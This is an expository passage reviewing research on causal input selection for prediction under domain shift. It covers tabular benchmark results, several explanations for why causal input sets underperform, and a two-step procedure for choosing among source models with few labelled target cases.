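The last three methods are designed to perform well in unseen domains. Their low scores may be partly because the experiment used random settings instead of tuned ones, but Nastl and Hardt tuned their models and also found no advantage for IRM and similar methods.

The large gap in the table is between the narrow causal set and the other two. With XGBoost, using all the inputs beat using only the arguably causal ones by just 0.3 points, and with three of the five methods the arguably causal inputs did better. XGBoost lost about 11 points from source to target with the causal inputs, and about 8 with either of the larger sets.

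### What such a comparison can test

These results do not contradict the theorems. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theorems' assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. For example, the worst-case guarantee for causal inputs assumes that the data include all the direct causes of the outcome and that the shift may be arbitrarily large.

The benchmarks bear on whether analysts can identify the stable inputs, from expert knowledge or from data, and whether using only those inputs improves predictions under the shifts and sample sizes that occur in practice. Even with a correct graph, an analyst could get better predictions by ignoring it and using all the inputs, if the shift is small and the unstable inputs are informative.

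### Explanations for the results

The simplest explanation is that the causal sets contained too little information. Nastl and Hardt classed five of 7,491 inputs as causal for predicting deaths in hospital, and eight of 54 for predicting voting. On seven of the 16 tasks, models with the causal inputs essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The accuracy of such a model equals the share of cases with that outcome, so it drops whenever the share does. This may be why the causal models often lost more accuracy than the other models did in the target.

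For prediction, the theory recommends the largest separating set rather than the causes alone. This set can also include stable effects of the outcome, such as the unshifted symptom in the skin-cancer example. Nastl and Hardt did not draw selection diagrams, so they compared all inputs with causes, not with separating sets.

A second explanation is that the shifts were too mild. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied to Nastl and Hardt with a simulation in which

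y = ax + s b r + noise.

Here x is a causal input and r stands for the non-causal ones. The multiplier s is 1 in the source and may differ in the target. (The equation describes an association. If it were the mechanism of y, r would be a cause too.) Suppose that b is 1, that r and the noise each have a variance of 1, and that r is unrelated to x. The mean squared errors in the target are then:

| s in the target | Causal input only | All inputs |
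|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

Machlanski and colleagues tested s = 1 and s = −1. The model with all inputs did better at s = 1, and the causal model did better at s = −1. The other rows show that dropping r helps only after the relation between r and y has lost half its strength. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, the causal inputs also did better only under a strong shift.

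Mild shifts are even harder to see when performance is measured by accuracy. If a patient's risk rises from 10% to 30%, the best yes-or-no prediction is still "no", so a model that still predicts 10% is as accurate as one that predicts 30%. The best classifier also stays the same across domains that are positive reweightings of one another if the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift. Nastl and Hardt argue that this holds for all positive reweightings, but label shift is also a reweighting, and it can change the best classifier. In the earlier sepsis example, a threefold rise in prevalence raised the risk after a high reading from 31% to 63%, which changes the best prediction from "no" to "yes".

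A third explanation is that the benchmarks are poorly suited to testing causal methods. Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a dataset is a good test only if misleading correlations reverse in the target or become much weaker relative to the noise. When they reverse, the benchmark lacks "accuracy on the line", a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy in the source and in the target. If a benchmark has that correlation, the model that performs best in the source will usually perform best in the target too, which leaves little for a causal method to correct. The results of Nastl and Hardt fit this account, since the same inputs performed best in source and target on every task.

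Benchmarks with a reversal would test more fairly whether causal methods work when they should. They would not show how often analysts meet such a shift, because their designers would have chosen them for having one. Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents of causal methods bear the burden of finding real datasets where the methods succeed. They suggest two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

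How methods compare also depends on the metric. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) presents a method that uses a causal graph to separate stable mechanisms from domain-specific ones. On real datasets, the method was competitive with others in average accuracy across domains and beat all of them in the worst domain. This is expected of a method that gives up some information to protect against large shifts.

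### Wrong inputs or hidden causes?

Nastl and Hardt may also have misjudged which inputs were causal. Machlanski and colleagues examined the three tasks with the largest performance gaps between models using only causal inputs and models using all inputs: income, public health coverage and voting. Many inputs that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome. For many non-causal inputs, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that there were hidden common causes.

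A third possibility is that the inputs are stable only together, like the two causes in the skin-cancer example, so a large change for a single input does not show that the whole set is unstable.

Nastl and Hardt checked for misclassification by adding or removing one input at a time, and by testing 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Almost none of the subsets clearly beat the full set. The task with seven inputs has only 128 subsets, so the search is very unlikely to have missed a much better one. The voting task has 54 inputs, so 500 subsets are a negligible fraction of the total, and the search could easily have missed a better one.

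The exceptions all came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Every subset that did better left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, and Nastl and Hardt could not explain the result. The effect of a cause may not be the same in every domain. For example, pupils in one domain may find the same skill harder than pupils in another.

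Algorithms were no better than experts at finding the causes. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) looks for sets of inputs that are stable across several sources and keeps the inputs common to all those sets. It found causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which relies on conditional independence tests, found some in four of 14. In the unemployment task, it chose the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

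Kostin and colleagues show how ICP can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose two source populations differ only in the first cause of skin cancer, while the target also differs in the second cause and in one symptom. Every set of inputs that contains the first cause is stable across the sources. The only input these sets share is the first cause, so ICP predicts from that alone and does worse in the target than a model with all the inputs.

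Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute these results to latent shift in *When Shifts Happen* (2026). In latent shift, the distribution of a hidden common cause U differs between domains, so the observed causes are not a separating set. Other inputs may carry information about U even if they neither cause the outcome nor result from it, and adding them helps for the same reason that proxies help. Dropping every non-causal input can therefore make the relation between the remaining inputs and the outcome less stable.

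This argument explains why extra inputs can help, and simulations support it. In one simulation, Y rises with X within every domain but falls with X in a regression on the pooled data, because U differs between domains. Adding a proxy for U corrects most of the error. According to *When Shift Happens*, the developers of WhyShift, another benchmark of tabular data, also recommend collecting inputs that make P(Y | X) more stable. Butler and colleagues expect that in healthcare, several parts of the joint distribution will usually shift at once.

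The evidence that hidden causes explain the benchmark results is weaker. *When Shift Happens* estimates how much P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) change across the eight datasets, and finds that all four do. But a domain that directly affects both the inputs and the outcome would produce the same pattern. The estimates for P(Y | X) also cannot be right. They measure how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the inputs are known, which for a yes-or-no outcome is at most one bit. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The paper's examples of possible hidden causes are suggestions from a language model.

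Of these explanations, weak causal sets have the most direct support, because restoring the arguably causal inputs closes most of the gap. Mild shifts and informative non-causal inputs can explain much of the rest. Hidden common causes are likely in social and medical data, but nobody has yet measured how much of the gap they explain.

### Choosing with a few target outcomes

An analyst with some labelled target cases does not have to decide in advance which inputs are stable. Kostin and colleagues ask how much causal knowledge helps in that situation. They study linear regression with d inputs, many labelled source cases and a much smaller number n of labelled target cases. The analyst lists candidate input sets, always including the full set. In the skin-cancer example, someone who does not know whether the symptom MT has shifted would list the two causes alone and the two causes with MT.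 The analyst then fits one model per set to the source data and uses the target cases to choose among the models or combine them.

A model's excess error is its mean squared error in the target minus that of the best linear predictor there. If the noise has a variance of 1, regression with d inputs on n target cases alone has an excess error of about d/n. With ten inputs, it takes roughly 1,000 target cases to reduce this to 0.01.

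Kostin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the excess error of their procedure is at most the smaller of two quantities:

- a constant times d/n, the rate for regression on the target cases alone;
- ε + Δ_max + 3r, where ε is the excess error of the best candidate.

The term r comes from the limited source data and shrinks in proportion to √(d/n_source). Δ_max is the largest gap in target error between the best candidate and any other that the procedure cannot rule out. If the source data are ample and the best candidate is nearly perfect, the procedure can rule out every candidate whose gap exceeds about log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates. When all the gaps are larger than this, Δ_max is zero and the procedure does as well as the best candidate. The minimum number of target cases still grows slightly faster than d, but it no longer depends on how small an error the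 analyst wants.

A rough calculation shows where the 1/n comes from. Suppose one candidate is the best possible predictor and another's target error is higher by Δ. For a single target case, the difference between their squared errors averages Δ and has a standard deviation of about 2σ√Δ, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The standard error of the average over n cases is about 2σ√(Δ/n), which is smaller than Δ when Δ exceeds 4σ²/n. Two predictors with similar errors make similar predictions, so much of the noise cancels in the comparison.

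If the best candidate is far from perfect, two candidates can have similar errors but very different predictions, so less of the noise cancels when their errors are compared. The general guarantee for picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample therefore requires gaps of about √(log(M)/n), where M is the number of candidates and n the number of target cases. Ignoring the log(M) factor, a gap of 0.01 then requires about 10,000 target cases instead of 100.

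### When the target sample is too small

The matching lower bound covers two candidates and unlimited source data. If n is below a constant divided by Δ, then every algorithm, including one that combines or ignores the candidates, has an excess error of at least Δ/8 in some populations, with a probability that does not shrink to zero. An algorithm that has to pick one of the two will have the error of the worse one in some populations. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the logarithm of the number of candidates is also necessary.

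The skin-cancer example shows what this means. The comparison is between the model with all four inputs and the best stable model, which uses the two causes and MT:

| Shift t | Error, all inputs | Error, stable model | Gap Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The last column gives only the scale of the target sample, because the theorems do not specify the constants. Near t = 1.2, it would take a large sample to tell the models apart, but a wrong choice would add only 0.007 to the error. The choice matters when the shift is large, and then a handful of target patients is enough to show that the model with all the inputs has failed.

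In linear models where the domain adds a shift of size t to some of the inputs, the same holds for almost all parameter values. The error of every candidate that is not a separating set grows in proportion to t², so about log(M)/t² target cases are enough to reject all such candidates, subject to the minimum sample. The procedure is guaranteed only to do as well as the worst of the stable models that remain. Distinguishing the causes alone from the causes with MT depends on the gap of 1/2 between them, which does not grow with the shift.

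Causal knowledge shortens the list of candidate sets, but the required sample size depends only on the logarithm of the list's length, M. Nine inputs give 512 possible sets. Cutting the list from 512 to two reduces log(M) from 6.2 to 0.7, which reduces the number of target cases needed by at most a factor of about nine. The analyst also cannot always shorten the list safely. Kostin and colleagues construct a model in which the outcome causes all the inputs and any of them may shift. Every subset of inputs is then the best choice for some possible target, so even an analyst who knows the graph exactly cannot rule any out.

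### The two-step procedure

The procedure first splits the target cases into two halves.

1. **Rule out harmful candidates.** Fit a regression to the first half of the target cases. Keep a source-trained candidate only if its predictions are close to those of this regression, allowing for the regression's own sampling error of about d/n. If no candidate passes, use the regression.
2. **Average and refine.** On the second half, compute a weighted average of the remaining candidates that favours those with low error. Drop every candidate whose predictions differ from the average by more than about log(M)/n in mean square, where M is now the number of candidates left. Repeat until no more drop out, then predict with the average. If a round would drop all of them, use the candidate closest to the average.

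The first step protects against negative transfer, which means doing worse with source data than without it. The second step averages the candidates because the average's error can approach that of the best candidate at a rate of log(M)/n, which selecting a single candidate generally cannot achieve.

Kostin and colleagues simulated the skin-cancer example with 1,000 source cases and only four or eight target cases. They compared three analysts: one who knew the graph and the shifted variables, one who knew only which sets were stable across two sources, and one who knew nothing and listed all 16 subsets. For small shifts, all three came close to the model with all the inputs. For large shifts, they came close to the best stable model, so a few labels made up for not knowing the graph. The analysts' knowledge mattered for medium shifts. With four target cases, the procedure did worse than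 the stable model at those shifts, and the gap generally grew with the number of subsets listed. With eight, the differences were much smaller.

### Light tunnels and genes

The real-data experiments used a physical apparatus and a set of gene measurements. The apparatus, a light tunnel from the Causal Chamber benchmark, contains a coloured light source, two polarizers and several light sensors. Its physics is well understood, so the causal graph is known. The task was to predict one sensor's reading from the others. The three source domains had 10,000 cases each, and the target domain came from an intervention absent from all three.

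Kostin and colleagues used invariance tests on the sources to list the candidate sets. The ordinary source model had the highest target error, followed by anchor regression and then ICP. The two-step procedure had a low error with few target cases. With more target cases, it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample.

In a second experiment, models estimated the light source's brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. The 21 candidates were linear models on top of CLIP, an existing image network, trained on different combinations of three source domains. Ordinary training, IRM and group DRO all did badly in the target domain and produced very similar models, because the sources were not varied enough. The two-step procedure moved smoothly from the best candidate towards the target-only model as the sample grew. Picking the best candidate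 sometimes did worse than using the target data alone.

In the gene experiment, the analyst had to predict one gene's activity from nine others after the experimenters suppressed one of the nine. ICP rejected every set of inputs, probably because so many unmeasured genes affect the measured ones. Kostin and colleagues therefore listed all 512 subsets of the nine genes, which amounts to using no causal knowledge.

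These experiments support the claim that choosing carefully among source models can help when there are few target labels. They provide much less evidence about causal graphs, because nobody chose the candidates from a graph drawn in advance, and only the first experiment used stability tests to narrow the list. The theorem also requires two constants to be large enough, but Kostin and colleagues replaced them with estimates that worked best in practice and may not be large enough.

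### Reusing a mechanism with different inputs

The candidates so far differ only in which inputs they use. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (May 2025), consider cases where no set of inputs has a stable relation to the outcome, but source and target share a mechanism that acts on different inputs. In their example, all variables are digits from 0 to 9, and the outcome is a difference modulo 10, with a random error in 9% of cases:

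- Source: Y = X₁ − X₂
- Target: Y = X₃ − X₂

P(Y | X) differs between the two domains, so an analyst looking for a separating set would discard the source data. But the rule "subtract the second number from the first" is the same in both, so an analyst who knows each domain's graph can learn it from the source and apply it to X₃ and X₂ in the target without any target outcomes.

An analyst who does not know the graphs can try every way of matching the inputs. For each number of inputs from zero to three, the method pairs every ordered choice of source inputs with every ordered choice of target inputs, and trains one model on the combined data for each pair. It also trains one model on the target data alone for each ordered choice of target inputs. This gives at most 98 models, and the analyst chooses between them using held-out target cases.

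Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that not knowing the graphs adds an error of the order of √(K m log(m)/n), for K sources, m inputs and n target cases. The proof assumes discrete variables, no hidden common causes of the inputs and the outcome, and a minimum probability for every combination of values. The extra error does not depend on how many values each variable can take, whereas learning the subtraction rule from target data alone means estimating a separate distribution for each of 100 pairs of digits. But halving the extra error takes four times as many target cases. The number of models also grows very fast. With ten inputs and one source, there would be about 30 trillion, so in practice the analyst would still need some knowledge of the graph to decide which ones to train.
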